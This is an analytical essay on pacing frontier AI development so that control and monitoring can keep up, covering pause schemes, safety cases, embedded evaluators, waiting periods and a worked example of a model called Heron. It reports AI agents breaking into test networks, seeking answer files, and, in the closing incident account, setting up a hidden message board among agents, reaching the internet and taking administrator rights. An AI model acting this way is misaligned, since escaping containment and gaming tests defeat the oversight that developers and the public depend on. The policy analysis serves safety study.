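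The economics blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that setting aside time for alignment research would achieve much. He was criticising *AI 2040*, a plan to hold AI at a high level of capability, use it to research alignment, and only then proceed. In a comparison quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he says aviation engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. They discover metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next problem, and they do not try to work out how to stop flying saucers from crashing before anyone has invented one. He thinks AI safety will also advance by patching, which requires working with the actual systems, and he expects alignment to happen by default.

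Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies with a story in which Decker falls into Hell, where slow and rather stupid demons enslave him and beat him for every mistake and escape attempt. He learns to make no mistakes and stay put. The roughly ten thousand demons, pleased with his work, now plan to clone him and his friends until they have ten million human slaves, and to give them all super-strength. The demons have followed Decker's method and patched every fault they observed. But they can infer very little from his obedience while he was weak about what he will do once he and the other slaves outnumber them a thousand to one. Unlike an engine with a hidden crack, he can behave better because he is being watched.

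This is a good reply to Decker's optimism, but it also casts doubt on how much developers can learn from today's models. If the demons can't learn much about a strong Decker by watching a weak one, developers may not learn much about later models by studying present ones. Unlike the demons, developers can read much of a model's reasoning and inspect some of what happens inside it, so how much they can learn now depends heavily on these methods.

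Decker's account doesn't really support faster development either. Aviation engineers can patch a fault because they have time between finding it and flying the next design. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi also quotes, points out that human friction used to create such intervals between AI models automatically, and that researchers used them to probe new capabilities and design better tests. Automated AI research would remove much of that friction, so he proposes artificial "buffers" between large steps in capability.

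### Whether dangerous capability comes first

This premise depends on how two dates compare, and nobody knows either one. The most relevant evidence on when dangerous capability will arrive is how much AI already speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's own account of this is mixed. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's researchers were each running the most experiments since it began counting in January 2025, and that several internal teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now handle much of it. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level research planning was a minimal share of the work researchers gave to agents.

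Based on internal results, Pachocki nevertheless expects that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and that the next few years will probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. He is in a good position to know, but outsiders cannot check those results.

Other forecasts are much less reliable. In August, Hammond extended a straight line through the dates of recent model releases and got a new frontier model roughly every day by January 2027. He wasn't sure that pace made sense, and he suspected that new models would be private by default by then. Public releases had not become daily by late November, when thezvi, in *AI #196*, was catching up on OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon.

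Amodei's 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027. He presents this as a worry about what could happen, and it depends on the assumption that agents will be about as misaligned as they were in July, which may be too pessimistic. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But he adds that alignment may not improve fast enough relative to general intelligence.

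The date when control will be ready is even harder to estimate, because people disagree about what would count as ready. At the present rate, it seems quite likely that dangerous capability would come first, but nobody has shown this. A developer can have a reason to slow down without being certain of it. Most people would want more time if there were a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe arriving before the means to stop it.

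### A worked example

How much a slowdown helps depends on how it affects the work on control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that critical capability is four doublings away, on a measure such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, and that adequate control needs 24 months of work.

Suppose developers need 24 months to establish control, and capability will double four times before they must have it in place. If each doubling takes 4 months, they have 16 months, which is 8 too few. If they slow development so that each doubling takes 8 months, they have 32 months, which is 8 more than they need.

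Now suppose that half of the control work depends on AI progress, perhaps because researchers need better models to help them, and that halving the speed of AI progress also halves the speed of this work. The independent half still takes 12 months, but the dependent half takes 24. If the researchers do one after the other, they need 36 months but have only 32, so the slowdown leaves them 4 months short.

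| Time per doubling | Share of control work that depends on AI progress | Months available | Months needed | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | none or half | 16 | 24 | −8 |
| 8 months | none | 32 | 24 | +8 |
| 8 months | half | 32 | 36 | −4 |
| 12 months | half | 48 | 48 | 0 |

More generally, let *s* be how many times slower than now capability grows, and *f* the share of control work that slows along with it. Then

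months available = 16*s*

months needed = 24(1 − *f*) + 24*fs*

When *f* is zero, slowing down by a factor of 1.5 is enough. When *f* is a half, it takes a factor of 3. When *f* is two thirds, no slowdown is enough, because each month added to the time available also adds a month to the time needed, so control arrives 8 months late however much development slows. Above two thirds, slowing down makes control even later.

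The argument depends on premise 4, that slowing capability growth does not slow the control work as much. If the premise holds, developers who have underestimated the work, or overestimated the time before danger, can in principle compensate by slowing down further. If control work requires ten years and none of it depends on AI progress, each doubling would have to take 30 months. That would be extremely hard to achieve, but it would allow enough time. If most of the control work depends on AI progress, slowing down further does not help.

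The example also assumes that capability would otherwise grow at a constant rate. Suppose instead that AI speeds up its own development so much that each doubling takes half as long as the last: 4 months, then 2, then 1, then half a month. Critical capability then arrives after 7.5 months. Keeping every doubling at 4 months would more than double that time, although nobody outside the companies would notice a slowdown. Some supporters of pacing want something like this. Dean Ball, who signed the employees' statement, says that most of the signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. In the example, control would come 8 months too late even if the rate stayed at today's level, and later still at a faster rate.

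The measures proposed or taken so far would also gain much less time than the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland and his colleagues modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, and found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's decision to start its next pretraining run six weeks late is estimated to delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and the model deserves some suspicion because the process it describes has never happened. Still, by these estimates, developers would need far stronger measures, or many of them together, to gain even one year.

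### How much of the control work depends on AI progress

Some of the best evidence against premise 4 comes from Pachocki, who wants AI development to slow down. He thinks researchers are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon, "at least without the help of more powerful AI". He also writes that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it and was key to the early AI assistants. The other is monitoring models' written reasoning, which became possible only with advances in reasoning models. If the field had slowed down before those advances, it would have waited longer for its main monitoring tool.

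We can't judge from two examples how much of the remaining work is like this. Thomas's wish list is a useful guide because it is fairly concrete. Building up independent auditors, investigating individual incidents in depth, designing ways to govern superintelligence and preparing for engineered pathogens would mostly go ahead even if models stopped improving. Automating alignment research and using large amounts of powerful AI labour on ambitious alignment projects depend much more on how good the models are. Interpretability is probably somewhere in between. Well under two thirds of the items depend on AI progress, but they could easily account for more than two thirds of the list's importance, since they are the ones that might solve alignment itself.

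Slowing AI progress does not take away existing models, however. During a slowdown, Anthropic's researchers would keep the help they get from Mythos Preview and lose only further improvement. The half-speed assumption is therefore too pessimistic about work that existing models can do, but too optimistic about work that needs a model nobody has built yet, because that work cannot begin until the model exists.

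Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to accelerate safety research "nebulous". If he is right to doubt them, slowing down would set back control research less than the companies fear. But people would then have to do more of the work themselves, which would take longer. In the example, if human researchers needed 60 months without better models, each doubling would have to take 15 months.

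A slowdown can also be designed to favour control work. Amodei's proposed waiting period would stop a new model from improving the capabilities of future models, but it appears to leave the model free to work on alignment and monitoring. A rule like this slows capability while giving control researchers the best available help. It works only if the two kinds of work can be told apart, and Decker says that alignment research "is simply capabilities research". He overstates the overlap, since an auditor who investigates why agents broke out of a test environment is not making them smarter. But research on human feedback helped to turn language models into useful products, and a company could have justified it as either alignment or capabilities work.

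### Capable models as a defence

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence. He says models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that agents will be able to reach all but the most secure infrastructure. Someone could also train a very capable agent to do harm, and it might become far more malicious than that person intended. People would need powerful AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection, including against engineered pathogens. Amodei likewise expects such systems, if well directed, to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

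If this is right, slower development could weaken the defences people would rely on when a developer lost control of a model.

Pachocki answers that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness", and that racing forward at all costs seems absurd once one understands how serious the stakes are. This does not fully answer the argument, because someone could want to build defensive models quickly without wanting to race at all costs.

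The rest of his essay gives a better answer. The defence he describes needs AI that is aligned as well as powerful, and he warned against scaling at full speed because alignment and monitoring are not good enough for it. A misaligned model given access to a country's power stations to protect them would be about as dangerous as the attackers. He also says there is a narrow window for using the best current models to tighten the security of critical systems. That work can start now, although a smarter model might do it better.

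A slowdown gives defenders longer to repair their systems before stronger attacks arrive if it includes the developers whose models attackers would use. If those developers carry on while the most careful ones wait, the defenders fall behind. The need for defence is therefore a serious argument against slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against slowing down together.

### What developers would do with the time

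In their essays, Amodei and Pachocki both promise to use the extra time well. Amodei writes that companies "must make wise use of the time we gain" and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they do. Pachocki wants to use increasingly automated research to pursue new ideas in alignment and monitoring, and says defence will be a primary focus of OpenAI's deployment efforts.

OpenAI can redirect its research. Pachocki believes the company could make its models better at mathematics with more focus, but says it does not prioritise this because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research are more urgent. This choice also shows how hard it is to spend time on control alone, because OpenAI plans to build an automated AI researcher and work on alignment with it, and the same researcher could bring dangerous capability closer.

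Companies may spend the extra time on products rather than on establishing control. A company that delays training its next model can sell the current one in the meantime. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and that Elon Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, says some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the listing. He thinks Amodei is mostly honest, since Amodei was asking for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose any.

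Senator Bernie Sanders made a more specific complaint in an August letter to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He wrote that their companies were "still racing ahead", and quoted their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with its safety procedures. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta had said that they would stop development in certain critical circumstances. Sanders argued that the time to pause or stop had come. It is debatable whether the exact conditions had been met, but a company that writes the conditions and decides when they apply can easily continue development.

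Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, who had endorsed Amodei's call, then said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. If he is right, there may be no extra time to establish control. Models would keep getting more capable inside the companies, where outsiders have less chance to notice that something is wrong. The new models that OpenAI and Google released in November are weaker evidence that research will not slow, because developers had hardly slowed down yet and a company can release a finished model while training the next one more slowly.

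How a company divides its people and computers can matter as much as how far it slows down. Developers could waste the extra time without acting in bad faith. In the example with 8-month doublings and no dependence on AI progress, control is ready 8 months early. If the company moves a quarter of its control researchers to product work, establishing control takes 32 months instead of 24, which uses up the whole margin. Moving staff and computers to control research can make a slowdown sufficient when it otherwise would not be. When half the control work depends on AI progress, it takes 36 months, 4 more than are available. If the added staff and computers make all of it go 25% faster, it takes about 29 months.

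Outsiders could check that division more easily than a chief executive's sincerity. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have let in might do it, although thezvi says the companies are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He has also shown interest in requiring a minimum share of computing power for alignment and safety work, but admits it is hard to define what would count. For example, a company could train its agents to follow instructions more reliably and record the computing time as safety work, even though the training also lets it sell the agents for more.

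## How development would be slowed in stages

A plan to slow AI development in stages has to specify when developers must stop, what they must stop doing, what conditions must hold before they resume, and who judges whether those conditions hold. The 2026 proposals differ considerably on these points, but many resemble a scheme from 2023.

### Coordinated pausing

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers should stop when a model fails a test, and not on a date that somebody picked beforehand. Their scheme has five steps:

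1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume once they have met set safety thresholds.

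Besides pausing training, the developer stops deploying such models, restricts access to similar ones that customers already use, and stops publishing related research. Nobody can restrict access to a model whose weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett want participants to keep frontier weights private. They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer pause: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or the law.

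Alaga and Schuett leave open which results count as a failure and which models count as similar. These are probably the hardest questions in the scheme. A threshold that is too high would let dangerous models through, while one that is too low would make every company pause constantly. Companies also have an incentive to conclude that their own models differ from a rival's model that failed. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but this is easy to agree on before anyone has specified which capabilities are dangerous enough.

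Antitrust law is another obstacle, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel. A shared auditor might reduce the problem, and legal compulsion might remove it. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on his blog thezvi, that companies have no antitrust issue when they agree to something in response to a law or a lawsuit.

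### Capability thresholds in company policies

Developers' safety policies already contain a version of the trigger. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical level if it could create unprecedented routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards during development. Training or deployment has to wait only if the required safeguards are not ready.

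OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall risk does not rise. This clause is understandable because OpenAI would gain little safety by waiting alone, but if several companies had a similar one, a single careless rival could lead them all to loosen their requirements.

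A company can also change its thresholds when its models get close to them. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. Much of the document dated from 2023, so it probably needed rewriting, and OpenAI was tightening its safeguards at the same time. Still, outsiders can't rely much on a limit that the company is revising just as the first model reaches it.

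Anthropic went further and in February 2026 removed its pledge to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. Seven months later, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible if the company thinks a promise to stop is worth making only when its rivals are bound by the same promise, which is roughly what it wrote in June. But this abandons most of the original idea, that a company would stop at the threshold whatever anyone else did.

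OpenAI's November proposal for common capability limits would make it harder for any one company to change the thresholds. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve and people become more capable.

The proposal leaves open how a staged slowdown would be enforced and what role governments would play, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out. Pachocki concedes that perplexity, the main suggested measure, is difficult to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so the proposal would have to rely heavily on its other evaluations.

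### Safety cases before training

A capability threshold allows training to continue until a test reveals a danger, whereas a safety case requires the developer to make a good argument, backed by evidence, that training is safe enough before it continues.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for making such arguments about reinforcement learning runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

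- Alignment: developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and set thresholds that block a run.
- Containment: they should let checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of frontier models attack the test environment, in order to find its gaps before a training run does.
- Monitoring: a live system should be able to alert someone on call and pause a run automatically. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.

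The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist have to approve a run, and the guidelines also provide for dissents. Zvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the veto isn't concentrated at one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a barrier stops it. This seems right, because if OpenAI recorded only successful escapes, its record would be empty after twenty blocked attempts and the twenty-first would come as a surprise.

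OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. A safety case for a training run is difficult partly because the model does not exist yet. A developer can reduce this problem by making the case for a short stretch of training, testing the result, and making a new case for the next stretch.

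The September guidelines also covered only reinforcement learning, not the model's later use by employees or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a fuller sequence. A model begins in research, without live internet access. It can then move to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment. Before each move it needs a safety review, in which reviewers ask whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can reach. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. The word "may" leaves the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI's own people also both write and approve the case for advancing a model, so the process depends on their willingness to turn down a run that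 has already cost a great deal of money.

### Embedded evaluators

Every other instrument depends on someone checking that a developer has stopped, waited or met a standard, and embedded evaluators can do that. They do not slow development by themselves. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* notes that AI companies promote outside evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it.

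Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

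METR saw much less for its previous review of the same Anthropic risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Excluding architecture is awkward because a model's architecture can determine whether it has to write out its reasoning, which many monitors read. Anthropic worries about leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when enough is at stake.

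Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plans, claims that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had considered most informative in a November report on how fast the company's models were improving. If so, readers could see METR's conclusions but could not judge the reasons for them.

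Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It takes independence to mean having no stake in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them, so evaluators who hope other companies will invite them have some reason to be lenient.

The small number of auditors is another problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with what they receive. Krell's company works in AI security and might gain from more auditing, but he has a point. Anthropic surveyed 130 of its research staff in March, so each METR employee would have to follow the work of at least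 20 researchers, all of whom have AI to help them produce more.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners sit inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank. METR can warn everyone that a training run is dangerous, but it can't stop it.

### From three steps to five principles

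The three steps that Amodei proposed in September were embedded evaluators, joint pacing by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while keeping export controls in place. His five principles of November turn much of the second step into an outline for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives their content:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally and release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
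2. A government agency, or a third party that the government has approved, tests models and audits companies. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities can block its release, its training or its internal use.
3. Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
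5. Safety and security standards rise with capability. If a model reaches a given level without meeting the standard for it, the authorities can block its training or deployment.

The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Amodei wants it to set minimum requirements that American states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable for the resulting harm, even if they complied with the law.

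The fifth principle is the closest to staged development. Training or deployment stops at a given capability level and continues only if a standard is met, and somebody outside the company decides. Much would depend on who chose the levels and the standards, a question that Alaga and Schuett also left open.

### A speed limit on recursive self-improvement

The waiting period in the fourth principle starts when a company finishes training a much more capable model, which is the simplest trigger of all these instruments. The wait ends automatically, with no evidence required, unless the responsible agency extends it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away, and says it would give people time for more safety tests. In the 14-day version Anthropic is trying out, the company can still use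 a new model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

The rule does not cap how capable a model may be, how much computing power goes into it, or how much better it is than its predecessor. It sets a minimum age for the models that help with capabilities research, and so limits how often the loop from one model to its successor can close. If building a successor with the new model's help takes *d* days and the wait is *w* days, the loop can close at most

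365 / (*d* + *w*)

times a year.

| Days to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait between generations of models would slow development more when models are built faster, as it should. It would have little effect while models take half a year to build, but a large one if AI ever builds them in ten days. Even if building a successor took no time, there could be only about four generations a year. But development would still be fast if each generation were ten times as useful as the last.

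A company could also get around the rule. It might train a series of models, each too small an improvement on the last to count as much more capable. It could have the new model do research that is labeled as safety work but also makes its successor smarter. The company would also still have its previous model during the wait, so if that model is nearly as good at research as the new one, the wait would slow the company very little.

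The choice of which models must wait would also affect competition. A rule that covered every company would preserve the gaps between them, because each company's wait would begin when its own model was ready. Anthropic's trial, however, applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote the law that way, a company that only caught up with the leader would not have to wait, and could gain up to 90 days on the leader.

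In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it is safe, and that the decision should also depend on informed democratic choices. This condition is stricter than Amodei's 90-day wait, but it is much harder to check because people will disagree about whether self-improvement has become safe.

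### Four options for the US government

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, has more detailed proposals. The group offers the federal government four options, from easiest to most difficult, and assumes that embedded auditors would enforce most of them.

The easiest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including those that companies use only internally. For example, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on running existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training. The pause would last until one of the better options was ready. The government could skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. Companies might prepare by generating training data in advance, and their engineers could still find ways to run models more cheaply. A court could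 also impose a similar pause. Florida's attorney general has asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties approve its safeguards, though Zvi does not know whether the case has merit.

Under the next option, companies could keep training with a small share of their computing power. They might have to use 70% of their total computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. Arguments about what counts as safety research have troubled other proposals for a minimum safety share. To avoid them, the government would require companies to publish the code and results from the 25%, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this share to make its models smarter would pay for all the work and hand the benefits to its competitors.

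A company may not want to use its real production code in safety experiments if it then has to publish that code. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it to 25% only when the rules seemed to be working. Its modelling assumes that published safety research would still help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power. Companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data, because a friendly customer could otherwise do their research for them. The government would measure how capable models were becoming and adjust the shares accordingly.

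The third option is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Only models that finished training at least nine months ago could help with AI research. By the formula above, the loop could close at most 1.3 times a year, however quickly AI built each successor. The public would probably get new models before the company could use them for AI research, and a misaligned model would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage that research or align its successor to itself. The group also thinks people who doubt fast self-improvement might accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect. Auditors would have to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research, which seems feasible but would take practice. The AI Futures Project recommends either this option or the fixed shares of computing power, but not both.

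The group would prefer to limit risk directly, if a government could do this well. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and each company would have to stay below, say, 1% a month. A company could then advance whenever it had a strong safety case, or lower its risk by using safer but less efficient designs. The group points out that this limit is high compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

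The 1% comes from an example in which racing ahead carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover and the limit lowers it to about 40%. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month would have a combined risk of about 42% after 18 months, which is how long the group assumes the dangerous phase would last at full speed. But slowing down makes that phase longer. If it lasted 30 months, the same 1% would add up to about 60%, and each company would have to stay below 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. The numbers are only illustrative, but a monthly limit has to become stricter as the slowdown gets longer.

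A limit on risk slows development most when development is most dangerous, whereas fixing shares of computing power gains most of its extra time early, when models are less capable. But a limit on risk is much easier to abuse. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Nobody can prove that an estimate of 0.8% should have been 1.2%, whereas an auditor can check whether a company spent 70% of its computing power on customers.

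The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly the point when AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now, but all want to try a moderate version immediately so that someone has experience with pacing before it becomes important.

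### The White House Accord and enforcement

The agreement that companies have signed asks for much less. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six AI firms signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers. In the first, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and try to ensure that the models do not break into other systems. In the second, an internal team checks that these controls work, and in the third, an external auditor does the same. In the fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

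None of these layers requires a company to slow down. They set no capability level at which training must stop, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor prescribes a testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. The accord could still help with staged development later, because a company that already has an auditor and a responsible board committee would find it easier to follow a binding rule.

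The government also has a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Officials finished it by 1 August, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported at the time that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework.

Zvi supports risk reports and audits but worries that they lack "teeth". He does not see how a law could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to satisfy SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and keeping another for its real decisions. All the leading laboratories already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test would change little unless failing had consequences.

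Amodei's outline contains a partial reply. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his second and fifth principles would let the authorities block training or deployment. That would be a strong power, but the law would still have to define an "unacceptable" risk precisely enough for an official to act on it against a company with skilled lawyers.

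Others object to the enforcement powers themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could shut it down. The AI Futures Project shares part of this worry, so it sees an advantage in rules about computing power that apply equally to every frontier company. Such rules are cruder than a judgement about risk, but they leave officials less discretion.

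### One model at the gate

Suppose a company is halfway through reinforcement learning on a model called Heron. If a model can break into more than 5 of 50 well-defended test networks, the company's policy forbids further training until the company has approved a new safety case. This example combines parts of several proposals, and all its test results are invented.

Two of the numbers in the plan for staged development come from OpenAI. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious security alert is a false alarm. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a central "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers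 don't have to build an off switch into each experiment.

| When | What happens | Condition of control |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, 9:00 | In a scheduled test, Heron breaks into 9 of the 50 networks. In three runs it also searches for the file with the answers, which sets off an alert. | Detect |
| Day 0, 9:30 | The duty officer cannot rule out a real problem and orders a stop. Within 35 seconds, every copy has stopped producing output. | Stop, with the authority and time to do so |
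| Day 0, evening | Engineers move Heron's weights to an isolated cluster, cancel its passwords and lock the logs. | Constrain |
| Days 1 to 3 | They trace what the copies changed, undo it, and go back to a checkpoint from before the searches began. | Reverse |
| Day 3 | The company gives the logs to its embedded evaluators and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models. | Information and independence |
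| Weeks 1 to 6 | Researchers find that 4% of the training tasks gave full marks for reading the answers. They repair the tasks, strengthen the barriers and build a better monitor. | Constrain and detect |
| Week 7 | Testers stage 300 escape attempts, and the monitor catches all of them. | Detect |
| Week 8 | The research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve a safety case. The evaluators publish their view, and a regulator could still block the run. | Authority and independence |
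| Week 9 | Training resumes, but only until the next scheduled test. | Detect and stop |

In week 9, Heron can probably still break into the nine networks, so the company can't require it to pass the original test before resuming. If the company trained Heron until the score fell below the threshold, it might only teach the model to do badly on that test. In its safety case, the company has to accept that Heron has the ability and argue that better training tasks, barriers and monitoring make it safe enough to continue.

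After the week 7 result, the company can be fairly confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of escape attempts like the staged ones, because a monitor that missed 1% would catch 300 in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the result is almost no evidence about whether the monitor would notice if Heron found a way out that none of the testers thought of.

There is also a gap before the first row. If the company tests Heron every two weeks, the model may have been able to break into well-defended networks for nearly two weeks before anyone knew. During that time, its barriers were the ones the company had considered adequate for a weaker model. To close the gap, the company would have to test more often or put the safeguards for the next threshold in place before Heron reaches it.

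The approvers might also refuse in week 8. If the monitor had missed 12 of the 300 attempts, the researchers would have to improve it and the testers would have to stage new attempts. No rule in the example limits how many times this could happen, or how long the company's investors and rivals would tolerate the delays.

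## What the incidents and training pauses of 2026 showed

In the Heron example, a duty officer who cannot rule out a real problem stops the run half an hour after the alarm. An alarm also went off at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not have to stop.

The events of 2026 provide fairly good evidence on whether developers had de facto control over their most capable models. The evidence on whether slowing down gave them more control is thin, mostly because they paused, repaired their safeguards and moved on to newer models at around the same time.

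### From the first note to the last shutdown

OpenAI described the break-in in two accounts of 26 August, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. The trouble began in an internal service that supplied agents with software packages so they could work without the open internet. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a file and used the service to leave a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, which gave agents that were supposed to work separately a shared message board.

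Most of the later events took place during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | They started the message board and reached the internet. | Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. |
| 26 and 27 June | They gained administrator rights over the package service. | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff on call advised against stopping the test. |
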